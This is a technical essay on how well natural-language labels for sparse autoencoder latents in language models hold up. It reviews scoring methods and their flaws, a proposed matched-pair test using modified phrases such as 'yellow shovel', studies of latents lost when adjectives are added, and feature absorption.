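A feature with $p = 0.9$ scores 0.8, and one with $p = 0.5$ scores 0. Faithfulness is about a feature's effect on output, and the rest of this comparison does not use it.

One latent in the FADE study responded to the expression "under someone's belt", as in having experience under one's belt, but its label was "belt". This is the same mistake as the "stop" label for "don't stop". Responsiveness and purity were high because the natural snippets that activated the latent contained the word "belt". Only the clarity score, which used newly written text, revealed the error. It was low because new texts about belts did not activate the latent.

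Puri and colleagues found a cluster of SAE latents like this, with low clarity but fairly high responsiveness and purity. Clarity was lower in larger SAEs. With labels from the public database Neuronpedia, it averaged 0.43 for an SAE with about 16,000 latents and 0.29 for one with about 65,000, perhaps because latents in a larger SAE are more specific and harder to describe exactly. They also found many neurons in Llama 3.1 8B whose labels had high simulation scores but low purity.

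Sentences that clearly match a label are still an easy test of it. *SAEExplainer* (2026) prompts a language model for diverse test sentences, but requires each one to "unambiguously match the feature description". A model that follows this instruction for "shovel" will describe people digging. It is unlikely to write about a toy shovel, and it should never write about the absence of a shovel.

### Why random text is an easy contrast

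Detection needs snippets that don't activate the feature, and researchers usually pick these at random. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which introduces labels in a structured language, uses 50 activating and 50 random snippets of 32 tokens each. According to Paulo and colleagues, a typical SAE latent activates in less than 0.01% of contexts, so random snippets will be almost entirely unrelated to its label.

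Suppose a latent fires on "shovel" only when no adjective comes before it, but its label is just "shovel". All 50 activating snippets mention a shovel, and none of the random ones do. A judge using this label gets every answer right, so the label scores 100%, even though it wrongly implies that the latent fires on phrases like "yellow shovel", "rusty shovel" and "broken shovel". The broader label "gardening tool" might score nearly as well.

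Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of non-activating examples needs work. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes the test harder by adding snippets on which the labelled latent is inactive but another latent with a similar decoder direction is active. For a shovel latent, these might be about spades or rakes. Such snippets test whether the label distinguishes the latent from its neighbours, which random text can't do. But they include phrases that modify "shovel" only if a neighbouring latent is active on them.

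The scores are also noisy. Van der Ben and colleagues measured how much of the variation in a score comes from lasting differences between features, where 1 means all of it and anything below 0.5 counts as poor. When they changed only which activating examples they drew, the result for detection was 0.18 on one model and 0.07 on the other, and for simulation it was slightly below zero. When they changed only the wording of the labels, detection was much steadier, at 0.82 and 0.93, but fuzzing was still unreliable, at 0.24 and 0.27. Scores also differed between the Pile and C4, two collections of general text, so specialised features can't explain all of the instability.

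A reliable score could still measure the wrong thing. Van der Ben and colleagues studied whether scores are consistent but left open whether those scores capture how well a label describes its feature.

### Sanity checks for the scores

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested the scores used to evaluate labels. They treat nearly every scoring method as a way of comparing two lists with one entry per input. One list shows how strongly the feature activates, and the other shows whether the label applies. Their first example is a neuron that fires on pets, tested on six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

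| Label | Share of activating pictures that fit the label | Share of fitting pictures that activate the neuron | Overlap (IoU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first column gives the scores from raters who see only the activating pictures. "Animal" does as well as "pet" there because this test doesn't penalize labels that are too broad. The second column doesn't penalize labels that are too narrow, so it can't separate "dog" from "pet". Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pictures that both fit the label and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do either. It is the only one of the three measures that scores "pet" above both "animal" and "dog".

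They turned this into two checks. The missing labels test takes a correct label and removes it from half of the inputs it applies to, which makes it too narrow. The extra labels test adds the label to random inputs until it applies to twice as many, which makes it too broad. A sound score should drop in both tests. They ran the checks on neurons and probes from image and language models, and on idealised neurons that match their concept perfectly. To pass, a score had to drop for more than 90% of the neurons in every version.

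Five of the 18 scores tested passed both checks: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1 score and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Plain accuracy failed both. AUC and balanced accuracy did not detect labels that were too broad when the label was used to predict the neuron, or labels that were too narrow when the neuron was used to predict the concept.

Correlation, the usual measure for simulation, detected the extra labels for over 99% of real neurons on a uniform sample, but for only 60% on the mixture of top and random inputs that researchers generally use to save money. To see why, suppose a concept occurs in 10 of 10,000 inputs. Doubling the number of labeled inputs wrongly labels 10 of the 9,990 that lack the concept. A random draw of 25 inputs has only about a 2.5% chance of including any of those 10, so the incorrect label nearly always gets the same score as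 the correct one.

Failures on modified or combined phrases fall within this blind spot. For example, the label "shovel" is too broad for a latent that fires on "shovel" but not on "yellow shovel". Oikarinen and colleagues list the same situation among the common failures of labels, where all the strong examples share a concept but the feature does not fire on many other inputs with that concept.

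Scores based on generated text, including clarity and PRISM's AUROC, have the reverse problem. They tend to favour narrow labels, because texts written from a label cover only part of what activates the feature. If a latent fires on every shovel but its label is "yellow shovel", texts about yellow shovels will all activate it and the label will look perfect. This matters less for label transfer, because generated text can still reveal a label that is too broad, as long as some of the text contains modified phrases.

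### Checking labels by hand

Scores say little about how often a label would mislead someone who relied on it. Parkhamchuk and Payne, in a project for the fall 2025 round of the research programme SPAR, read the labels for the first 50 latents of one SAE on the model Gemma 2 2B. The labels came from Delphi, the open-source library by Paulo and colleagues. They judged 19 of the 50, or 38%, to be inadequate:

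- Seven were too broad or too narrow for what activated the latent.
- Seven described input patterns when the latent seemed to be about what the model would write next.
- Two were factually wrong. One said "short substrings" for a latent that fired on tokens ending in "u".
- Three were too long or unclear to be useful, including one of 89 words where 14 would have done.

Fifty latents from one layer are a small sample, and the same people set the criteria and judged the labels. The 38% includes labels that failed any of several criteria, including readability, so it doesn't estimate how many would fail on modified phrases. The seven labels with the wrong breadth come closest to such an estimate.

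Parkhamchuk and Payne then asked interpretability researchers, who could also try their own prompts and steer the model, to write careful labels for 27 latents. These labels averaged 58% on detection, while Delphi's averaged 85%. For one latent, Delphi's label was the phrase "so far", which scored 97.5%. The human label added that the latent also fires on "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59%. Weaker activations make up over 98% of the total and are much messier than the top ones, so an accurate label needs qualifications. Claude Haiku 4.5, the fairly small language model that did the scoring, handled qualifications badly, though a stronger model might have done better. Still, choosing labels by detection score can favor those that leave out the details that matter for modified phrases.

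They also built an AI agent that could test a label by experiment. For a latent that seemed to be about video, the agent wrote sentences about music videos. These did not activate the latent, which suggested that it was actually about recorded evidence. The agent could also write pairs of sentences that differed in a single element, and sentences meant to disprove its current hypothesis. It nevertheless scored slightly below Delphi, at 81% on detection. In one run it made 45 attempts at rewording a label, gained two percentage points, and did no further experiments.

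Scores can also be far lower than Delphi's 85%. A small 2026 comparison covered 40 latents from an SAE on Gemma 3 27B. Each latent had two labels, one based on its five strongest examples and one based on the output of a tool that translates activations into text. Both kinds of label scored close to chance on detection and fuzzing, even though the test used the next ten strongest examples. One latent got a label about Redbubble, an online marketplace, because its top three examples mentioned it. But the fourth looked like a page from a honey shop, the seventh was a software release note, and the eighth described an Indian bandit. The results don't show whether five examples are too few, the latent has no short description, or the test is flawed.

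### Labels written as formulas

A label would be easier to test on combinations if it specified which ones should activate the feature. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, wrote labels as logical formulas, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" for a neuron in an image network. This label can be tested on modified nouns because it implies that the neuron should fire on brown water but not on blue water.

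A search program started from a fixed list of about 1,100 concepts that people had marked in a set of images. For each neuron, it found the concepts that overlapped best with the neuron's activations, as measured by intersection over union (IoU). It then combined each candidate with another concept using AND, OR or NOT, kept the ten best formulas, and repeated the process until the formulas reached a maximum length.

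The best single-concept label for one neuron was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A ten-concept formula raised the IoU to 0.17 and showed that the neuron responded to sports fields in general, except football fields. Across all neurons, the average IoU rose 68%, from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for ten-concept formulas, but most of the activity remained unexplained. The formulas also described only the strongest activations, because Mu and Andreas counted a neuron as active on just the top 0.5% of image locations. A later method, Clustered Compositional Explanations, splits the activation range into five bands and finds a separate formula for each.

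Mu and Andreas tested the formulas by editing inputs to make what they called "copy-paste" examples. The non-blue water neuron contributes to the class "swimming hole". When they made the water blue in a picture of a swimming hole, several networks classified it as "grotto" instead.

Mu and Andreas did the same with a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. One neuron's formula consisted mainly of the word "nobody" appearing in the second sentence, and the neuron pushed the model towards answering "contradiction". The model correctly judged that "The ladies are cooking" follows from "Three women prepare a meal in a kitchen". When they changed the second sentence to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", which the first sentence neither proves nor contradicts, the model answered "contradiction". The neuron apparently responded to the word "nobody" even when "but" changed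 its meaning.

The main advantage of these tests is that they use new combinations, which don't have to come from a dataset. However, Mu and Andreas picked the examples by hand to show that such edits can work, and they don't report how often the edits fail. They also mainly looked at the model's answers, which depend on many neurons at once. To measure how well a label transfers, a researcher would need to choose many edits in advance and record the activation of the feature itself.

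### A matched-pair test for modified phrases

The methods above supply the parts of a better test, though none of them contains all of it. The idea is to keep a sentence fixed and change only the phrase that the label is about. For a latent labelled "shovel", with the application reading chosen in advance, one set of sentences could look like this:

| Sentence | Should the latent fire? | What it tests |
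|---|---|---|
| The shovel stood by the gate. | yes | the plain case |
| The yellow shovel stood by the gate. | yes | whether the label survives a modifier |
| The blick shovel stood by the gate. | yes | the effect of adding any word at all |
| No shovel stood by the gate. | no | whether the latent tracks only the word |
| The rake stood by the gate. | no | confusion with a related object |
| The yellow rake stood by the gate. | no | whether the modifier itself sets off the latent |

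The meaningless word "blick" serves as a control. An adjective changes the meaning of a phrase, but it also adds a token and makes the phrase less common. If "blick" weakens the latent as much as "yellow" does, colour probably has little to do with the effect. The control is imperfect because a model may represent "blick" as a brand or a type of shovel, so it makes sense to use several such words.

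All the modifiers come before the noun, so the researcher can measure the latent's activation at the noun in every version. The researcher should also write the sentences without first checking which ones activate the latent. Otherwise, the test repeats the selection problem behind the original label.

Two numbers then describe the result. Recall, $R$, is the share of phrases that should activate the latent and do. The false alarm rate, $F$, is the share that should not activate it but do. (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng use "recall" differently, because they treat the label as predicting the feature instead of the other way round.) Balanced accuracy combines the two:

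$$A = \frac{R + (1 - F)}{2}$$

Here is an invented example, with 100 phrases that should activate the latent and 100 that should not in each row:

| | Recall | False alarms | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 90% | 2% | 94% |
| Modified phrases | 55% | 40% | 57.5% |

The label scores 94% on ordinary text but 57.5% on modified phrases, only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. Label transfer is $T = 57.5 / 94$, or about 0.61.

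Reports should give recall and the false-alarm rate separately, because latents with different faults can have the same balanced accuracy. A latent with 100% recall and an 85% false-alarm rate has a balanced accuracy of 57.5%. It fires on nearly every phrase containing "shovel", so changing its label to "the word 'shovel'" might fix the problem. A latent with 15% recall and no false alarms has the same balanced accuracy, but it misses most of the modified phrases that describe shovels.

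The controls help to explain the drop. Suppose that recall with "blick" is 60%. Then 30 of the 35 points of recall lost between ordinary text and "yellow shovel" come from adding any word, and only 5 from the adjective's meaning. Suppose also that the latent fires on 25% of plain sentences about rakes and spades. Then 23 points of the 38-point rise in false alarms come from using harder non-matching text than random text, and would have appeared without any modifiers. A fair value of $T$ should therefore use equally hard non-matching text in both rows.

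Balanced accuracy is also a poor guide to how the latent behaves in everyday use, because shovels are rare. If one snippet in 1,000 is about a shovel, then 100,000 snippets contain 100 that should activate the latent, and it fires on 90 of them. It also fires on 2% of the other 99,900, or 1,998 snippets. Only about 4% of its activations would be about shovels, despite its balanced accuracy of 94%. The sanity checks found this weakness in balanced accuracy for rare concepts. A test with equal numbers of matching and non-matching phrases avoids the problem when comparing plain and modified text, but the result doesn't carry over to a natural corpus.

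With 100 phrases per cell, chance alone can move a recall of 55% by about 10 points in either direction. Comparing each modified sentence with its own plain version recovers some precision. If the plain versions in the modified set also activate the latent 90 times out of 100, the fall to 55 might consist of 38 sentences on which the latent stopped activating and 3 on which it started. Those 38 are worth examining first, starting with how far the pre-activation fell in each.

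## Adding adjectives to a noun

Bolik and colleagues ran the experiment closest to this matched-pair design. They put a noun into a fixed sentence, added adjectives in front of it, and recorded which latents stayed active on the noun. The main difference is that they tracked the whole set of latents active on the noun, which they call its signature, rather than one labelled latent at a time. The experiment therefore measures how stable that set is, which is only indirect evidence about whether any particular label holds.

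### The union test

The idea they wanted to test is that a signature works like a bag of properties. Putting "yellow" into the bag shouldn't make "shovel" fall out. Write $S_i$ for the signature of one concept on its own, $S_j$ for that of another, and $S_{ij}$ for the signature when both are present. If the bag picture is right, $S_{ij}$ should equal the union $U_{ij} = S_i \cup S_j$. Three scores measure how close it comes:

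$$\text{recall} = \frac{|S_{ij} \cap U_{ij}|}{|U_{ij}|} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|S_{ij} \cap U_{ij}|}{|S_{ij}|} \qquad \text{Jaccard} = \frac{|S_{ij} \cap U_{ij}|}{|S_{ij} \cup U_{ij}|}$$

Suppose one concept activates latents 1, 2 and 3, another activates 3 and 4, and the pair activates 1, 3, 4 and 7. The union of the two concepts' latents is 1, 2, 3 and 4. The pair doesn't activate latent 2, so recall is 3/4. It also activates latent 7, which isn't in the union, so precision is 3/4. Both mismatches lower the Jaccard score, which is 3/5.

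Bolik and colleagues first ran this test on synthetic activations, where they knew the right answer. They picked 10, 50 or 100 directions in a 50-dimensional space, as close to perpendicular to each other as possible, to represent concepts. To make each training activation, they switched each concept on with a probability of 0.2 and added up the directions of the active concepts. They trained ReLU SAEs with between 8 and 100 latents on 15 million of these activations, then gave each SAE two concepts separately and their sum.

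The SAEs nearly passed, with all three scores mostly between 0.8 and 1.0. Narrow SAEs trained on 10 concepts had the weakest results. Their recall dropped while precision stayed close to 1, so some expected latents were missing but few unexpected ones appeared. A plausible reason is that an SAE with too few latents has to mix several concepts into one latent, whose activation can fall below the threshold when concepts combine.

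A larger version had 1,000 dimensions and up to 5,000 concepts. SAEs with far fewer latents than concepts did badly, and scores rose sharply once the number of latents was comparable to the number of concepts. With 5,000 concepts, some SAEs passed despite having fewer latents than concepts. This is encouraging because real SAEs probably also have fewer latents than concepts. In a third version, Bolik and colleagues took their directions from the decoder of a real SAE trained on Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model. Wide SAEs passed again, but SAEs with around 200 latents did noticeably worse.

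An SAE can pass the union test, at least under very favorable conditions. The directions were nearly perpendicular, unlike the three in a plane that cancel one another out. More importantly, the experimenters built the activation for each pair as the exact sum of its members' activations. If signatures fail the test on real phrases, the SAE may be at fault, or the model may not be adding activations in the first place.

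### Two hundred nouns and their adjectives

For the main test, Bolik and colleagues put together 200 sequences by hand. Each starts with a bare noun and adds as many as five adjectives, mostly for colour, size and condition. Every phrase appears in the frame "This is a ...", and the signature covers only the noun's tokens. If a noun splits into several tokens, its signature consists of every latent active on at least one of them.

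They used public SAEs for eight models: Gemma 3 in five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Writing $t_0$ for the bare noun, $t_k$ for the noun with $k$ adjectives and $F_\ell(t)$ for the noun's signature at layer $\ell$, they defined the lost-latent rate as:

$$R_\ell^{(k)} = \frac{|F_\ell(t_0) \setminus F_\ell(t_k)|}{|F_\ell(t_0)|}$$

The numerator counts the latents that are active on the bare noun but inactive once the adjectives are added. This is only half of the union test, because it checks whether the noun's latents stay active but not whether the latents for "yellow" become active.

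Here is an invented example with unrealistically few latents:

| Label | Activation on "shovel" | Activation on "yellow shovel" |
|---|---|---|
| shovel | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| gardening tools | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| metal objects | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| noun straight after "a" | 0.4 | 0 |
| very short sentence | 0.1 | 0 |
| yellow things | 0 | 2.5 |

Five latents are active on "shovel". Two of them are inactive on "yellow shovel", so the lost-latent rate is 2/5, or 40%. A latent for yellow things also becomes active on "yellow shovel", but the rate doesn't count new latents.

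Forty per cent is also typical. On real phrases, most of the rates fell between 20% and 60%. In the synthetic test, a recall of 0.8 to 1.0 means losing at most a fifth of the expected latents.

With one adjective, the loss grew with depth, from relatively few latents in early layers, which deal more with individual words, to about half of them in deep layers. Going from one adjective to five added roughly another 20 percentage points, but most of this increase came early, and the curve flattened after the second adjective. Bolik and colleagues also compared each phrase with the one just before it in the sequence, so "yellow shovel" was the baseline for the phrase with two adjectives. The biggest loss usually came at the first step, from the bare noun to one adjective.

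They suggest that the first adjective changes the kind of phrase the model is processing, and that later ones add to a description that has already begun. A simpler explanation is also possible. The word before the noun is an article in "This is a shovel", but an adjective once one or more adjectives are added. Any latent that responds to a noun directly after "a" will therefore stop activating at the first adjective, and further adjectives will make no difference to it.

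### Why latents drop out

To find out what happens to the lost latents, Bolik and colleagues first checked whether these latents had been active earlier in the network. They applied the SAE from the layer where a latent was missing to the activations of all earlier layers. In Gemma 3 270M, few of the latents lost in early layers had been active before. The share rose to about 60% in the middle layers and fell again in later layers. Across the Gemma models and GPT-2, the share peaked at 50% to 80%. It stayed near 40% in Llama and reached about 80% in Mistral. In most Gemma models, the earlier activity was usually on the noun itself.

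This is evidence against the idea that the adjective keeps the model from ever representing what these latents stand for. In many cases, the model seems to have represented it at the same word a few layers earlier, and then stopped. But an SAE trained on one layer is an imperfect detector for another, and a deep layer has more layers before it in which a latent could have fired. The same percentages for latents that stayed active after the adjective was added would be a useful comparison. The result doesn't help someone who monitors only a single layer, since the latent is still inactive there.

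Bolik and colleagues next checked the lost latents' pre-activations. A latent may be silent because the activation no longer points in its direction, or because the activation points against it. The researchers counted a pre-activation as near zero if it was within $\theta$ of zero, and as negative if it was below $-\theta$. They set $\theta$ to the latent's own threshold for JumpReLU SAEs and to 0.1 for the others. In Gemma 3 270M, about 80% of the lost latents that had been active earlier were near zero at the noun, and few were negative. Results were similar for most of the other Gemma SAEs and for Llama. So in these models, the adjective doesn't usually make the pre-activations of the noun's latents negative.

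In Mistral, almost all the lost latents were negative, meaning that their pre-activations were below −0.1. Mistral may actively suppress them, but the cutoff could also explain the result. Bolik and colleagues chose 0.1 based on angles between vectors of length 1, but pre-activations also grow with the length of the activation. Mistral's SAEs use a plain ReLU, so a lost latent has a pre-activation of zero or less. If pre-activations in these SAEs are typically several units in size, nearly every silent latent will be below −0.1, whether or not anything is suppressing it.

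Most of the lost latents in GPT-2 fitted neither description. This may be because its SAEs are TopK SAEs, in which even a latent with a clearly positive pre-activation is set to zero if enough other latents have higher pre-activations.

"Near zero" is also a broad category. It includes a latent that drops from just above its threshold to just below it, which is a rounding problem. It also includes one that drops from five times its threshold to zero, which would mean that the adjective has changed how the model represents the noun. The check can't distinguish these cases because it uses only the latent's final activation.

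Another possible cause is interference between the adjective's directions and those of the noun's latents. Bolik and colleagues simulated this without any adjectives. They took the activation at the noun and added a random mixture of up to 2,000 decoder directions, with the mixture scaled to the same length as the activation. They ran three versions, in which the mixture's weights were all positive, mixed in sign, or all negative.

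In the Gemma models, only positive mixtures removed many latents, and in some layers they removed about as many as real adjectives do. But they did so mainly in the early and middle layers, whereas real adjectives remove the most in deep layers. In GPT-2, Llama and Mistral, all three kinds of mixture removed many latents. Real adjectives cause similar losses in every model, so interference, whose effects vary so much between models, is unlikely to be the main cause. Bolik and colleagues conclude that it may contribute but isn't enough by itself.

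That seems fair for random interference, but a mixture of 2,000 random directions, equal in length to the activation, is a crude approximation of the word "yellow". An adjective adds a few particular directions, which might overlap with the noun's latents far more or far less than random ones do. Adding only the directions of the latents that "yellow" activates would approximate the word more closely.

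Another possible cause of the lost latents is absorption, in which a specific latent, such as one for painted tools, fires in place of more general ones. Bussmann and colleagues found significantly less absorption in Matryoshka SAEs than in other designs on Gemma 2 2B. Bolik and colleagues reasoned that if absorption were the main cause, Matryoshka SAEs should lose latents in a visibly different pattern, but they did not.

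This comparison is weaker than it looks because all the Gemma SAEs in the study are Matryoshka SAEs and none of the others are, so it also compares Gemma with three other models. If Gemma were more prone to losing latents for some unrelated reason, that could hide the benefit of the Matryoshka design. Matryoshka training also reduces absorption without removing it. Absorption could therefore still explain a good part of the loss. Settling the matter would require training both kinds of SAE on the same layer of the same model.

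In the last check, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote labels for up to 100 lost latents per layer, and for as many surviving latents and randomly chosen ones, then scored the labels by detection. Lost latents tended to score slightly lower than survivors, but the averages were often within each other's error bars. So lost latents can be labelled about as well as other latents, at least as measured by detection, which rarely tests modified phrases.

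### What a lost latent means for a label

A loss of 40% does not mean that 40% of labels fail when an adjective is added, because the rate covers every latent active on the noun, whatever its label. In the invented example, the rate is 40% but every label holds. The latents labelled "shovel", "gardening tools" and "metal objects" stay active. The other two have labels about the form of the sentence, and they correctly drop out because the noun no longer follows "a" directly and the sentence is longer.

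The rate can also be low when the one label we care about fails. If the shovel latent had dropped out and the other four had stayed, the rate would have been only 20%.

How much the rate reveals depends on how much of the signature is about the noun. Let $q$ be the share of latents on the bare noun whose labels name the noun or something true of it, and let $L$ be the share of those that drop out. If $R$ is the overall rate, then:

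$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{R + q - 1}{q}\right) \le L \le \min\left(1,\ \frac{R}{q}\right)$$

With $R = 0.4$ and $q = 0.8$, at least a quarter of the noun's own latents must be lost. With $q = 0.2$, anywhere from none to all of them could be lost. Some of them must be lost only when $q$ is greater than $1 - R$, which here is 60% of the signature.

Real signatures probably don't come close to that. The SAEs used for the study's main results have a target of 60 to 150 active latents per token. Some of those on "shovel" will be about tools and digging, but others presumably respond to the grammar of the sentence, the kind of text it could belong to, or the word likely to come next. When Parkhamchuk and Payne checked 50 labels by hand, they found seven latents that seemed to be about what the model would write next. A latent of that sort is likely to change when an adjective is added, because people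 say different things after "This is a shovel" and "This is a rusty shovel".

Sorting the latents by label would have taken fairly little work. GPT-4o-mini had already written labels for a sample of lost and surviving latents, so a reader or another language model could mark the ones that name the noun. The loss among these would measure label transfer much more closely. It would still cover only phrases on which the latent should fire, because the 200 sequences contain no negations and most of their adjectives don't stop the noun from applying, so a shovel they describe is still a shovel.

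The rate also gives every latent equal weight, however strongly it fires. The two lost latents in the example had activations of 0.4 and 0.1, out of a total of 11. A rate based on strength would measure how much of the original activation has gone:

$$R_s = \frac{\sum_i \max\big(f_i(t_0) - f_i(t_k),\ 0\big)}{\sum_i f_i(t_0)}$$

Here $f_i(t)$ is the activation of latent $i$ on phrase $t$. The five latents lose 0.3, 0.4, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1, a total of 1.5 out of 11, or about 14% instead of 40%. Equal weighting can also understate the loss. If the shovel latent fell from 6.0 to 0.1, it would still count as surviving under the original rate.

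Some weakening is defensible in any case, since people also become less sure of a noun's typical properties when it gains a modifier. The rate doesn't show whether the real losses are mostly weakly active latents turning off or strongly active ones dropping sharply. That is probably the most important question it leaves open, and the activations on the bare noun would be enough to answer it.

Some evidence from TopK SAEs suggests that weakly active latents are the most likely to turn off when text changes. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) reworded sentences while keeping their meaning and recorded which latents turned off. In an SAE on GPT-2, the active latents closest to the cutoff turned off 94.1% of the time, and those furthest above it 0.6% of the time. If adding an adjective affects latents the way rewording does, and if other kinds of SAE behave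 similarly, the strongest latents on a noun should mostly stay active, but both are big assumptions.

A TopK SAE can also lose latents because it limits how many can be active at once. If "shovel" activates the maximum of 32 latents and "yellow" brings in eight new ones, eight of the old latents must drop out, a rate of 25%, even if all the old latents score as high as before. The SAE doesn't always reach this limit, because a latent also needs a positive score to be active. Huang and colleagues point out that when an SAE allows many active latents, the lowest-ranked ones it selects often have negative scores, which the ReLU then sets to zero.

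So the losses in GPT-2 are partly due to the fixed limit on how many latents can be active at once. Such limits can't be the general explanation, because Gemma and Mistral lose latents at similar rates, and their SAEs can activate as many latents as clear their thresholds.

### Whether any extra word would do the same

Bolik and colleagues ran no controls with a meaningless word such as "blick", a neutral filler, or an unrelated word elsewhere in the sentence. We therefore can't tell from their data how much of the loss comes from the adjective's meaning and how much would follow from any change to the text before the noun.

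The nearest substitute comes from a different experiment. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, altered 1,000 English prompts in six ways that left a chosen phrase intact, and recorded which latents were active on the last token of that phrase. One prompt was "Maya bought two tickets for the jazz concert at the downtown theater". They used 27 SAEs on eight models, most of which also appear in the adjective study. One of their measures is the share of originally active latents that go silent, which is the same formula as the lost-latent rate. These are the averages for four of the changes:

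| Change to the prompt | Latents lost |
|---|---|
| an unrelated sentence in front | 46.9% |
| a wrapper such as "Prompt:" around it | 47.8% |
| extra punctuation | 18.7% |
| words swapped for others of the same type | 13.3% |

In the first row, the added sentence is unrelated to the theater; it might be about an office window that someone closed before lunch. Still, nearly half of the latents on the last word stop activating, about as many as one adjective removes in the deep layers of the models that Bolik and colleagues tested. Losses of that size can evidently occur even when the noun has no added modifier.

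A whole sentence is a much bigger intervention than one adjective, though. An extra comma may be closer to a nonsense word, and it causes less than half as much loss as the sentence does. Most of the loss in deep layers would come from the adjective if "blick" behaved like a comma, but hardly any would if it behaved like an unrelated sentence. The prompts also differ. Mei and Ma used sentences of 5 to 30 words, and one extra word presumably matters more in a four-word sentence. Their figures suggest the missing control is important, but they can't replace it.

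Position is one known source of such losses. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) describes latents that track how far a token is from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence. Gao and colleagues found that the two most frequently active latents in their GPT-2 SAEs track position, with one firing more as the text goes on and the other firing more towards the beginning. In the frame "This is a ...", adding one adjective moves the noun from fourth place to fifth, which could push some of these latents across their thresholds whatever the adjective means. These latents are unlikely to account for much of the total loss, because Gao and colleagues describe only a few, while losing 40% of a signature of 60 to 150 latents means losing 24 to 60.

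The missing control matters less for Bolik and colleagues' claim that SAE latents do not combine like a bag of properties. In a bag, adding a nonsense word or a sentence about an office window shouldn't remove anything either. If "blick" removed as many latents as "yellow", that would be even stronger evidence against the bag picture. But we could no longer conclude that the adjective's meaning causes the loss, or draw any conclusion from it about how the model combines colours with shovels.

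If the adjective's meaning causes the effect, the feature's label might need a qualification such as "shovels, unless described". If any change to the phrase would have the same effect, the label is fragile in general, and a qualification about adjectives would be too narrow.

### Typical birds and overlapping signatures

The adjective experiment grew out of a study of typicality. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) asked whether language models group things as people do, and whether they also represent a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin, as people do. They digitised human ratings of 1,049 items in 34 categories from three psychology studies of the 1970s and compared them with the internal vectors of more than 40 models.

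For the first question, they clustered the items by the similarity of their vectors and compared the clusters with the human categories using adjusted mutual information (AMI), which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement. AMI averaged around 0.55 at each model's best layer, so models recover the categories reasonably well. For the second question, they measured the similarity between each item's vector and its category name's vector, then correlated these similarities with the human ratings. The correlations were below 0.2 for most models that generate text. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, scored 0.004, 0.108 and 0.081 on the three sets of ratings with vectors from its input layer.

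Older and simpler models did better. BERT-large scored between 0.25 and 0.38 at its input layer, and Word2Vec, a 2013 method that gives each word one fixed vector, scored between 0.35 and 0.44. The layers that best separated categories were generally worse at reproducing typicality, so a researcher who picks a layer for its clean categories may get one that reproduces typicality poorly.

Bolik and colleagues tested whether SAE signatures would do better than raw activations, since individual latents are supposed to be closer to human concepts. They placed each word in the frame "This is a ..." and measured the similarity of two words by the Jaccard overlap of their signatures. On categories, signatures usually did somewhat worse. In GPT-2 the best layer reached an AMI of 0.22 with signatures and 0.30 with raw activations, and in Llama the scores were 0.30 and 0.43. But in the three largest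 Gemma models, the best SAE did slightly better than raw activations.

For most categories, the correlation between signature overlap and human typicality ratings was near zero, in every model and with every type of SAE. Overlap did follow the similarity of the raw activations, though not perfectly. SAEs seem mostly to preserve the similarities between words in the model's activations, which have little to do with typicality. Bolik and colleagues suggest that the instability of signatures when adjectives are added may help explain why overlap matches human judgment so poorly.

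Other tests have found some weak effects of typicality on language models' predictions. *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (Misra, Ettinger and Rayz, 2021) found modest but positive effects in earlier models. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) used Italian categories and compared the probabilities a model assigned to two sentences of the form "X is a type of Y". Llama 3.2 3B gave the higher probability to the example that people think of more readily in 47% of pairs when the two examples were close, and in 61% when they were far apart. Chance is 50%, so the effect is weak in this small model, but it increases with the distance between the examples, as expected. Typicality may affect a model's predictions without showing up in the overlap between two sets of latents.

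The result also provides almost no evidence for or against the typicality reading of a label, on which a latent labelled "bird" should fire more strongly on "robin" than on "penguin". Jaccard overlap can't detect this difference because it treats a latent as either on or off. If the bird latent fired at 5 on "robin" and at 1 on "penguin", it would contribute the same to both overlaps, and the dozens of other latents in each signature would have a much larger effect. The direct test would correlate the bird latent's activation on each bird with the human typicality ratings that Shani and colleagues have already digitised.

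## General features that fall silent when specific ones fire

When a latent stops firing on a modified phrase, a more specific latent may be firing in its place, which is called absorption. Bolik and colleagues could not determine how far absorption explains why some latents stop firing when an adjective is added. Spelling provides clearer evidence because what a label implies there is indisputable.

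### A "starts with S" latent that misses "short"

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, looked for latents that track a word's first letter. They showed Gemma 2 2B a few words with their first letters, followed by a new word whose first letter the model had to supply, and recorded the activation at the new word. They trained a linear probe for each letter, then picked the latent whose encoder row was closest in direction to the probe.

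In one SAE on layer 3, the latent for S, number 6510, had an F1 score of 0.81 as a detector of words starting with S. (F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of a latent's activations that are correct.) It fired on most of these words but not on "short", although the probe classified that word correctly.

Latent 1085, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants of the word, fired there instead. Its decoder column was only about a fifth as similar to the S probe as latent 6510's, but latent 1085 fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the S direction to the reconstruction.

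Chanin and colleagues tested which latents the model's answer depended on by setting each one to zero and measuring how far the correct letter's score fell relative to the other letters' scores. On "short", latent 1085 had by far the largest effect, but zeroing it made little difference once they had removed the S direction from its decoder column. The reconstruction therefore still contained the information that "short" starts with S, in a latent that most people would label "short".

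### Why sparsity rewards the gap

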